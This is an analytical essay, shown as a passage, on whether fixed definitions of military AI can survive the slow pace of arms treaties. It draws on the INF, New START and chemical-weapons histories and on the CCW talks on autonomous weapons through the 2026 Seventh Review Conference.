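# AI progress and the pace of arms treaties: can a fixed definition of military AI last?

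## What an arms treaty has to define, and why speed matters

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states try to stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions cover the weapons themselves but not the technology behind them. Other agreements cap the number of weapons each side may keep, or restrict how armed forces may use a weapon in war. Agreements can be binding treaties, political promises or even unspoken understandings. In every case, states have to know what they have agreed to give up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts from antiquity onward, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call that clarity essential.

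An arms treaty's clarity depends on how it defines what it covers, and negotiators settle that definition at one point in a technology's development. Diplomats tend to take years to negotiate a treaty, while companies replace their artificial intelligence (AI) models and chips within months. A definition of military AI that diplomats agree on today may fit the technology badly by the time the treaty applies.

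A treaty goes through several stages. Governments agree on a mandate, which sets the subject of the talks. Delegations then negotiate a text, and governments sign it. A signature alone usually does not bind a state. The state must also ratify the treaty, or formally consent to it, in many countries after a vote in the legislature. The treaty enters into force when it begins to bind its parties, usually after enough of them have ratified it.

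The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, on April 8, 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the Senate approved it on December 22. Both houses of the Russian parliament voted in late January 2011, and the treaty entered into force on February 5. Once a treaty is in force, its wording stays the same unless the parties amend it, and an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it. Negotiators write the definitions during the negotiations, so the definitions are already somewhat old when the treaty takes effect.

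### Three kinds of definition

A *parameter definition* identifies what a treaty restricts by a measurable quantity. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers and to have none thereafter (Reagan Library, 1987). The two figures are thresholds, the values at which the rule starts or stops applying.

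A *functional definition* classifies a system by what it does. One defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A weapon of any size, speed or range could fit that definition. States dispute the exact wording in their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty.

A *purpose-based definition* classifies a weapon by what its makers designed or intended it to do. Protocol IV of the CCW prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, see this choice as a way to avoid predicting how lasers would develop, and judge the ban a success so far.

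Negotiators can combine the three, as the INF Treaty did. It set range figures and described how each kind of missile flies. It also applied a test of purpose, exempting ballistic missiles that a state had developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the earth's surface.

### Why negotiators like numbers

A number leaves little to argue about if the parties also agree how to measure it. The INF Treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the longest distance to which its owner had tested it, and the range of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. Monitoring was based on satellites and other remote sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the two sides added inspections at agreed sites. Each government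 could compare what it observed with the figure in the treaty and judge whether the other had violated it.

With a number, negotiators also did not have to measure what worried NATO governments. The Soviet SS-20 missile could reach most of their countries from Soviet territory but could not reach the United States. These governments feared that Washington might hesitate to answer an attack on Europe if doing so put American cities at risk. Negotiators could not measure that fear directly, so they used range as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real concern. They treated warheads similarly. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

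A proxy can fail to track the concern behind it. Russia flew its RS-26 missile about 5,800 kilometers in May 2012, but only about 2,050 kilometers in each of two later tests. The Congressional Research Service found that the long flight seemed to place the missile outside the ban, although several observers suspected that Russia meant it for targets at the prohibited distances. A similar gap can open unintentionally as technology improves. *Drift* is the growing gap between what a fixed threshold covers and what its drafters wanted it to cover.

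A treaty can also draw a clear line without using numbers. Scharre and Lamberth give the bans on gas and blinding lasers as good examples. Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit some uses. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules and still worked for long periods, but only two states had to agree on them, and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime. An agreement on AI would probably need many more parties.

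### Drones and glide vehicles

The INF negotiators defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path. The United States later fielded armed drones, and in 2014 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that these "evidently are covered" by the definition (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations*, 2014). The US State Department replied that a missile makes a one-way trip, while a drone returns for reuse (DefenseMirror, *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*, 2017).

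A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, as a ballistic missile's warhead is, but it can maneuver after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). New START defined a ballistic missile as one with a ballistic trajectory (the path of a thrown object under gravity) "over most of its flight path." The formal US position was that gliders fell outside this definition, according to *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Heller (2026), in *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law*, adds that gliders arguably met neither of the INF Treaty's missile definitions, because they skip in and out of the atmosphere and so may spend most of their flight neither following a ballistic path nor supported by aerodynamic lift.

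Both disputes were about the descriptions of flight that accompanied the INF Treaty's range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The range itself was as clear in 2019, when the treaty ended, as it had been in 1987. A definition without any figures can therefore become outdated too.

It is less certain how much of the damage came from the wording. Both governments understood the difference between a drone and a cruise missile. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in October 2019 that no combat drones existed when the two sides signed the treaty. He also said, according to TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty*, that Russia had proposed a protocol to exclude them and that the United States had refused. This is only Russia's account. The United States had a larger grievance, a Russian cruise missile that it considered a violation, and Russia pressed its own complaints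 harder after the State Department published that finding in 2014. According to the American Society of International Law, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov was still citing the drones when Russia suspended its obligations in February 2019. The old definition gave Russia an argument, but a better definition would probably not have saved the treaty.

The glide vehicles were not a complete surprise either, since Soviet engineers were working on them in the 1980s. In an agreed statement attached to START I, the 1991 forerunner of New START, negotiators excluded "so-called boost-glide vehicles" from the term for air-launched ballistic missiles, according to treaty documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The drafters of New START still kept the phrase about a ballistic trajectory. Russian officials once said that systems without such a trajectory should not count toward the treaty's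 limits. By December 2019, Arms Control Wonk (2019) reported, Russia had chosen to treat its own gliders as intercontinental ballistic missiles under New START. Parties can keep applying a definition that no longer fits very well if they want to.

### What "military AI" covers

"Military AI" is a loose term. It covers weapons that choose their own targets, decision-support software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets and plans to a commander, and cyber tools that find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. It also covers general-purpose models, which companies build largely for civilian customers but which armed forces can use for almost any of these tasks. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think a treaty banning it outright would resemble a 19th-century agreement on "No industrialization." They expect states could at most restrict particular uses.

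Most of what makes these systems distinctive is software, which an outside observer cannot see. A weapon that picks its own targets may look the same as one that does not. An autonomous vehicle's sensors may be visible, but the algorithm that interprets their data is not. A country probably could not observe what role AI plays in a rival's nuclear command system. Inspections help less than they do with missiles, because a state could change the software after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile.

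The INF Treaty produced a small version of this problem. Russia complained that American launchers for missile-defense interceptors, deployed in Romania and planned for Poland, could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, since the US Navy uses the same type of launcher at sea for both. US officials answered that the land version lacked the software and fire-control hardware needed to fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service thought Russia might be hard to convince. Earlier agreements had required observable differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty had no such rule.

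Hardware is easier to restrict. AI models run on specialized chips, which officials can count and test, and since 2022 the United States has used measures of chip performance to limit exports. A treaty could also limit *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Both measures are proxies for what the finished system could do in a war, which governments have no agreed unit to measure.

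### The argument to be tested

The case against fixed definitions of military AI, as it applies to numbers, runs as follows:

1. Arms treaties take years to make.
2. Once in force, they take years to change.
3. AI changes within months.
4. A fixed parameter in a treaty on military AI therefore loses its meaning before the treaty binds anyone, or soon afterward.

Each of these premises can fail separately. A few states with a shared worry might agree quickly, and the first premise would then describe little more than past habits. The second matters less if a treaty allows a committee to revise a figure without a formal amendment. The third is true of AI only in general. Prices, chips and the abilities of models may all change at different speeds, and the speed that matters for a treaty is that of the particular quantity in its text.

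The fourth statement follows from the other three only if technical change alters the relation between the measured quantity and what worries states. This hardly happened with missile range. However missiles changed after 1987, the distance from Russian territory to the capitals of Western Europe stayed the same, and a missile that could fly 4,000 kilometers still threatened the same cities. A threshold for chip performance or training compute would need a similarly stable link to military effect.

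## How long arms treaties take to negotiate and enter into force

The argument against fixed definitions of military AI begins with the premise that arms treaties take years to make. The table gives dates for twelve well-known agreements. The dates of signature and entry into force are public record, but dating the start of talks takes some judgment. For most agreements, the table uses the month when governments began work under a mandate, or a joint public commitment, to produce a treaty. For the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it uses the month when the United States submitted a first draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva, and for the ban on blinding lasers, the month when experts began preparing the conference that adopted it. States do not sign CCW protocols such as this one, so the table gives its date of adoption instead.

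| Agreement | Formal talks begin | Signature | Entry into force | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (warships) | Nov. 1921 | Feb. 6, 1922 | Aug. 17, 1923 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests, except underground) | Oct. 1958 | Aug. 5, 1963 | Oct. 10, 1963 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| NPT (spread of nuclear weapons) | Aug. 1965 | July 1, 1968 | Mar. 5, 1970 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
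| SALT II (long-range nuclear forces) | Nov. 1972 | June 18, 1979 | Never | 6.6 | – |
| INF Treaty (ground-launched missiles) | Nov. 1981 | Dec. 8, 1987 | June 1, 1988 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Feb. 1984 | Jan. 13, 1993 | Apr. 29, 1997 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Jan. 1994 | Sept. 24, 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 | – |
| CCW Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | Feb. 1994 | Oct. 13, 1995 | July 30, 1998 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
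| Mine Ban Convention | Oct. 1996 | Dec. 3, 1997 | Mar. 1, 1999 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Feb. 2007 | Dec. 3, 2008 | Aug. 1, 2010 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| New START (long-range nuclear forces) | May 2009 | Apr. 8, 2010 | Feb. 5, 2011 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Arms Trade Treaty (conventional arms exports) | July 2010 | June 3, 2013 | Dec. 24, 2014 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Governments signed the agreements a median of 2.8 years after formal talks began. The Washington treaty took 12 weeks and the Chemical Weapons Convention almost nine years. Ten of the twelve agreements entered into force, a median of 4.4 years after talks began, with a range of 1.7 to 13.2 years.

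These figures depend heavily on the starting point, because most of the treaties were under discussion long before formal negotiations began. The Soviet Union proposed ending nuclear tests in May 1955, more than three years before the formal conference opened. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began gathering experts to discuss blinding lasers in 1989, and CCW members discussed both mines and unexploded munitions for years before other forums banned mines and cluster bombs. If we count from such earlier points, the median time to entry into force rises to about eight years.

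The table also leaves out talks that produced no treaty. NATO and Warsaw Pact states negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without result. Negotiators worked on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons but has never produced a text. Counting these three, along with SALT II and the CTBT, as efforts that never brought a treaty into force moves the median only to 4.9 years, but it means that a third of the fifteen efforts failed. Including more failed talks would raise that share, but nobody keeps a complete list.

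### Where the years go

Agreeing on a mandate to negotiate can itself take years. The Conference on Disarmament set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 but allowed it only to identify the issues. Members did not authorize full negotiations until 1984. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, 17 years after the group was set up.

Negotiators can take longer to agree on what a treaty's limits cover than on the limits themselves. In November 1974, at a two-day summit in Vladivostok, the American and Soviet leaders agreed on SALT II's central limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side. The two countries took another four and a half years to finish the treaty. They spent much of that time deciding what the limit covered, in particular whether a Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire had enough range to count, and how to treat cruise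 missiles.

Disagreement over verification delayed the nuclear test ban. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check for hidden underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would accept three. They never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Thirty years later, negotiators of the chemical weapons ban had to work out how inspectors could enter civilian factories without exposing commercial secrets, and their annex on inspections is far longer than the treaty's main text.

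Domestic politics can delay or block a treaty after it is signed. In January 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never voted on it. The Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999.

Negotiators also decide how many ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. The cluster munitions convention required 30, the mine ban 40, the Arms Trade Treaty 50 and the chemical weapons ban 65, and any states could count toward these totals. The Washington treaty needed all five of its signatories. For the CTBT, negotiators listed 44 states with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify. Nine of these ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The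 CTBT took under three years to negotiate but has still not entered into force three decades later.

### The treaties that went quickly

Of the ten agreements that entered into force, only the Chemical Weapons Convention took a decade or more, although arms treaties are often said to take that long. Several others also took roughly that long if the count includes the lead-up to negotiations, but some were quick even by that measure.

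The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the best-known example of a fast negotiation, but a mixed one. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and initialed the treaty ten days later. They could move that quickly because they had argued about a test ban for almost five years and knew each other's positions in detail. The change came in the months after the Cuban missile crisis, with the decision to leave underground tests out of the ban.

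New START also built on older work. The two presidents ordered talks in April 2009, with START I due to expire that December, and their delegations could use definitions and inspection methods that both militaries had relied on for 15 years. The Washington conference had less earlier work to draw on, but it dealt with warships, which were unusually easy to count. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened it by naming the ships that each navy should scrap, and five governments that all wanted to save money settled the main terms within three months.

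The Mine Ban Convention differs in that its supporters moved quickly only after leaving the usual forum, the CCW. CCW members spent more than two years on land mines and in May 1996 agreed only to restrict them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Governments that wanted a ban drafted it among themselves and finished the text in September 1997 at a conference in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States stayed out after failing to get the exceptions it had asked for, including one for Korea. Russia and China also stayed out.

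Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions. In November 2006 CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban. Three months later, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to finishing one by the end of 2008, and they met that deadline. CCW members kept discussing a weaker protocol until 2011, when that effort collapsed.

### Autonomous weapons: the first thirteen years

States brought autonomous weapons to the same forum, the CCW. This framework treaty was adopted in 1980 and now has 128 parties, which add a protocol for each type of weapon they decide to restrict. They decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision.

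In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the mandate covered only informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to all of them. The group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because states had not paid their dues, and the group met that November instead. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

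Progress from there was slow, and several countries raised objections. After one session that ran until 3 a.m., Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* blamed those two governments for a minimal outcome and reported that they had objected even to naming human control as a critical issue. Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament group that favors a treaty, so its accounts are not neutral. Other countries also obstructed the talks. In 2021, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), delegations led by India and Cuba opposed most of a draft report. The Belgian chair could issue it only as a personal summary, and the review conference that December had little to work with.

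The mandates from these meetings changed by a few words at a time. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In July 2022 the group adopted what Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, called another hollowed-out report, although most delegations had supported a much fuller draft. In November 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind, and gave the group until the end of 2026 (United Nations, 2025). Arguments over procedure had become so common that the annual meeting in November 2025 used a shortened format. Reaching Critical Will reported that delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes.

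Political pressure came mostly from outside the CCW. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly asked CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that the 2026 deadline would realistically be missed, and that some countries might take a treaty elsewhere if the CCW could not agree (Le Poidevin).

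The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, the chair later told the conference's preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript. The elements include a description of the weapons and measures for keeping them within existing law, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, and a way to switch the weapon off. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles. The group's members had not agreed on any prohibitions, and a widely supported ban on weapons whose behavior users cannot predict had dropped out of the text.

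### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The parties had to decide what to do with these elements at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 21. They hold such conferences about every five years, a schedule that the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) traces back to the first one. Missing a chance to decide at one conference can therefore mean waiting about five years for the next.

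Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama moved first to start talks on an AI weapons treaty, proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol before the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On October 23, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the CCW committee, proposed a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold, who gives the most detailed public account of the talks, writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

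The United States submitted its own plan on November 4 for a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. American officials argued that governments could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. They also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These details and those of the adopted decision come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN's final document and the governments' working papers.

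| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference. According to Stanciuc (2026), who relays Politico's reporting in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other participants continued informally to get around its veto. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

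Early in the week, a clear majority still backed the committee chair's plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the main source for what happened to it behind closed doors. By Thursday evening, negotiators had put all the plan's operative parts in square brackets, the usual mark for disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, a term few in the room seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then made several concessions during the night. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

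At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft text no longer promised a treaty but proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted "prohibitions and restrictions". The diplomats announced the deal at 4:30, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

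Under the final document, the expert group is to write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten more in 2028, when it reports. Since it also adopts its report by consensus, any party can block a recommendation for a protocol.

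The 2026 decision uses the word "elaborate" but not the phrase "a legally binding instrument", so the word matters less than the coverage suggested. In 2009 the General Assembly used both when it called a conference "to elaborate a legally binding instrument" on the arms trade, and the result was the Arms Trade Treaty.

### Who objected, and how many were in favor

The final document does not record which states objected or why, but Løvold names Russia and the United States. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Given these positions, several other governments might have used their vetoes if Russia had not.

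More states support negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons than support a legally binding one. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee on October 29, 163 states voted for a resolution urging CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument, which did not have to be binding. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. For a binding instrument, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count midway through the conference, and a Swiss news report excerpted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, gives a figure of nearly 100.

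The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for two more years. The decision is an advance on the 2023 mandate, since the group now has to write the instrument and not just its elements, but it is a clear defeat compared with what most of the conference wanted on Monday.

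A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. Between 1995 and 2003 the parties adopted the laser ban, the revised rules on mines and a protocol on unexploded munitions, and each took between 2.6 and 3 years to enter into force. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028, nobody objects and the parties adopt it at once, then at a similar pace it could bind its first members around the middle of 2031, 17 years after the first expert meeting.

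### Procedure or lack of will?

Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil said after the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats are very slow. The new mandate provides 20 meeting days over two years, although Brazil and its partners had been ready to schedule 25 in 2027 alone. The group will not meet for most of the time between now and 2028. Diplomats can move faster, as they did at the Dublin conference, which lasted 12 days and completed the cluster munitions treaty.

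The CCW's history suggests that the consensus rule alone does not explain the delay. At their first review conference, in Vienna in the fall of 1995, the parties took up blinding lasers and land mines together. They agreed to ban the lasers but deadlocked on the mines. The same rule applied to both, but many armies depended on mines and none yet depended on blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons are closer to mines in this respect, and increasingly so as armies buy them. In the INF talks, another example from outside the UN, Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 and the two sides did not meet again on the subject for 16 months. Once Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to settle intermediate-range missiles separately from the dispute over missile defense, they finished the treaty within the year.

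Consensus rules can delay a text that nearly every state accepts. India blocked the CTBT in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10 by 158 votes to 3. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty on March 28, 2013, and the Assembly adopted it five days later. These votes shortened the negotiations but did not win over the states that had objected. India has never signed the CTBT and, as one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, has helped keep it from doing so.

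For this reason the case for consensus is stronger than its results in Geneva make it look. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which are among the states whose autonomous weapons matter most, all belong to the CCW. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the slowest agreement in the table, also worked by consensus, including those from Washington and Moscow. The convention now has 193 parties, and in 2023 the last party with a declared stockpile finished destroying it. The Japanese government has argued that rules on autonomous weapons need the participation of the states with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 agrees, because a protocol without those states would, in its view, restrict Japan but not its neighbors.

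The weakness in this argument is that states can take part in negotiations without having to accept the result. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and in May 2026 the laser ban had 111 parties, fewer than the CCW itself. If the strongest military powers can weaken a text and then decline to join it, the other states have accepted a weaker text and gained very little in return. Russia had no instructions in November to accept even the word "negotiate", which makes this a practical concern as well as a theoretical one.

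States that lose patience have two ways forward, one of which is inside the CCW. Article 8 of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol and requires a conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that over 70 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August 2026. They included 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, one more than the 65 needed for a majority. Some of the 66 might not vote to force a conference over Russian and American objections, and by CCW custom the conference itself would again work by consensus.

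States can also leave consensus-based talks and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the mine and cluster bans did, or use the UN General Assembly. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly took less than four months to write a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty can still do a good deal without the largest powers. The mine ban attracted more than 160 parties and led to the destruction of tens of millions of stored mines. But such treaties have limits in a serious war. Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine and the United States has supplied them, since neither is bound by the cluster ban, and several European members have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack. Autonomous weapons may be even harder for a member to give up if its rivals keep them, because their advantage is partly speed.

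If a separate process began at the start of 2027 and moved at the pace of the two earlier bans, its treaty would enter into force between mid-2029 and mid-2030. That is a year or two sooner than would be possible through the CCW, even with no further objections. The United States and Russia would almost certainly not join.

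## How long it takes to change a treaty already in force

A treaty on autonomous weapons that entered into force in 2030 would contain definitions from the late 2020s. How quickly its parties could update them would depend on whether they needed a full amendment or could use a simplified procedure for technical annexes, a decision by a standing commission or an agreed interpretation of the existing words. States that have made only a political promise can revise a shared list. The table shows how long seven changes took to come into effect once governments had agreed on them.

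| Change | Route | Agreed | Took effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material convention, wider scope | Full amendment | July 8, 2005 | May 8, 2016 | Parties that ratify it |
| Adapted CFE Treaty (conventional forces in Europe) | Full amendment | Nov. 19, 1999 | Never | – |
| CCW, extension to civil wars | Full amendment | Dec. 21, 2001 | May 18, 2004 | Parties that ratify it |
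| Chemical Weapons Convention, new nerve agents | Annex procedure | Nov. 27, 2019 | June 7, 2020 | All parties |
| New START, five more years | Option in the original text | Jan. 26, 2021 | Feb. 3, 2021 | Both parties |
| ABM Treaty, which missile defenses count | Agreed interpretation | Sept. 26, 1997 | Never | – |
| Wassenaar export lists, 2025 revision | Political agreement | Dec. 4, 2025 | Mid-November 2026 at the earliest in the EU | Exporters, through national or EU law |

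### Full amendment

Any party can usually propose an amendment. The parties adopt it at a conference, and each government then has to ratify it, much as it did the original treaty.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, mainly required states to guard nuclear material during international transport. In July 2005 its parties agreed to extend that duty to nuclear plants and to material that stays within one country. Almost nobody opposed the change, yet it took nearly 11 years to enter into force. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it, and the number of ratifications needed rose from about 75 in 2005 to 102 in 2016 as more states joined the original convention. The United States had pressed for the amendment, and the Senate approved it in 2008, but Congress did not pass the necessary criminal laws until 2015.

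The CCW originally applied mainly to wars between states. In December 2001 its parties agreed to extend it to civil wars. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force two years and five months later. But it binds only the parties that have accepted it, fewer than 100 of the 128, so for the rest the convention still applies mainly to wars between states.

Amending the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) required the agreement of all 30 parties. The 1990 treaty capped the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons that two groups of states could keep in Europe. One of those groups, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved the following year. In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with a separate ceiling for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it unless Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, so the original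 limits for the two groups stayed in force. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and left it in November 2023.

The same 30 states had managed a smaller change in less than a year. In May 1996 they redrew the map of the treaty's northern and southern flanks, where Russia wanted to keep more equipment, and the new rules entered into force in May 1997. Each state could have blocked this agreement too, but it dealt with only one problem and left the rest of the treaty unchanged.

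### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has two procedures for changing its text. Article XV makes amending the main text very difficult. A third of the parties must support holding a conference, where a majority of all parties must vote in favor and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favor must then ratify the amendment. The parties have never completed this process.

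The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change most of its annexes without ratification, provided the change concerns only administrative or technical matters. A party sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who evaluates it within 60 days. The 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal. If no party objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands, and an approved change binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces it. The process should therefore take about a year. In 2004 the parties used it to let Libya turn a former weapons plant into a pharmaceutical factory after the deadline for such conversions had passed, and the new rule took effect in January 2005.

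The drafters required every change to the Annex on Chemicals to go through this procedure. The annex lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. For more than 20 years nobody changed the schedules, despite published accounts of a newer family of Soviet nerve agents, the novichoks. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered these accounts in 2011 but could not verify them.

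On March 4, 2018, someone used such an agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the diplomacy that followed. On April 4, Guatemala was the first to raise the possibility of changing the schedules. Two weeks later Russia, which denied any part in the attack, suggested that the director-general draft the changes, but only a party to the treaty can formally propose them. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on October 16. Russia answered at the end of November with five proposals of its own.

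The Executive Council endorsed the first proposal on January 14, 2019, 90 days after its submission. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, mainly because one group of chemicals in it did not meet the criteria for listing. On April 9, just before the waiting period ended, Russia objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. Both proposals then had to go to the annual conference of all the parties.

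Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and the conference adopted both proposals together on November 27. The changes took effect for all parties on June 7, 2020 (OPCW, 2020), just under 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. Without the objections, the Western proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months sooner. The conference can decide such matters by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus, so Russia could delay the change but could not have stopped it alone.

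The two sides also disagreed about how much the new entries should cover. Russia's versions of the two main families of chemicals covered seven molecules, while the Western versions covered about 300 billion possible ones by Kelle's count, not counting variants with rings of carbon atoms. Russia complained that some of these might not be very toxic. But a broad entry makes it harder for a chemist to avoid the list by altering a molecule slightly.

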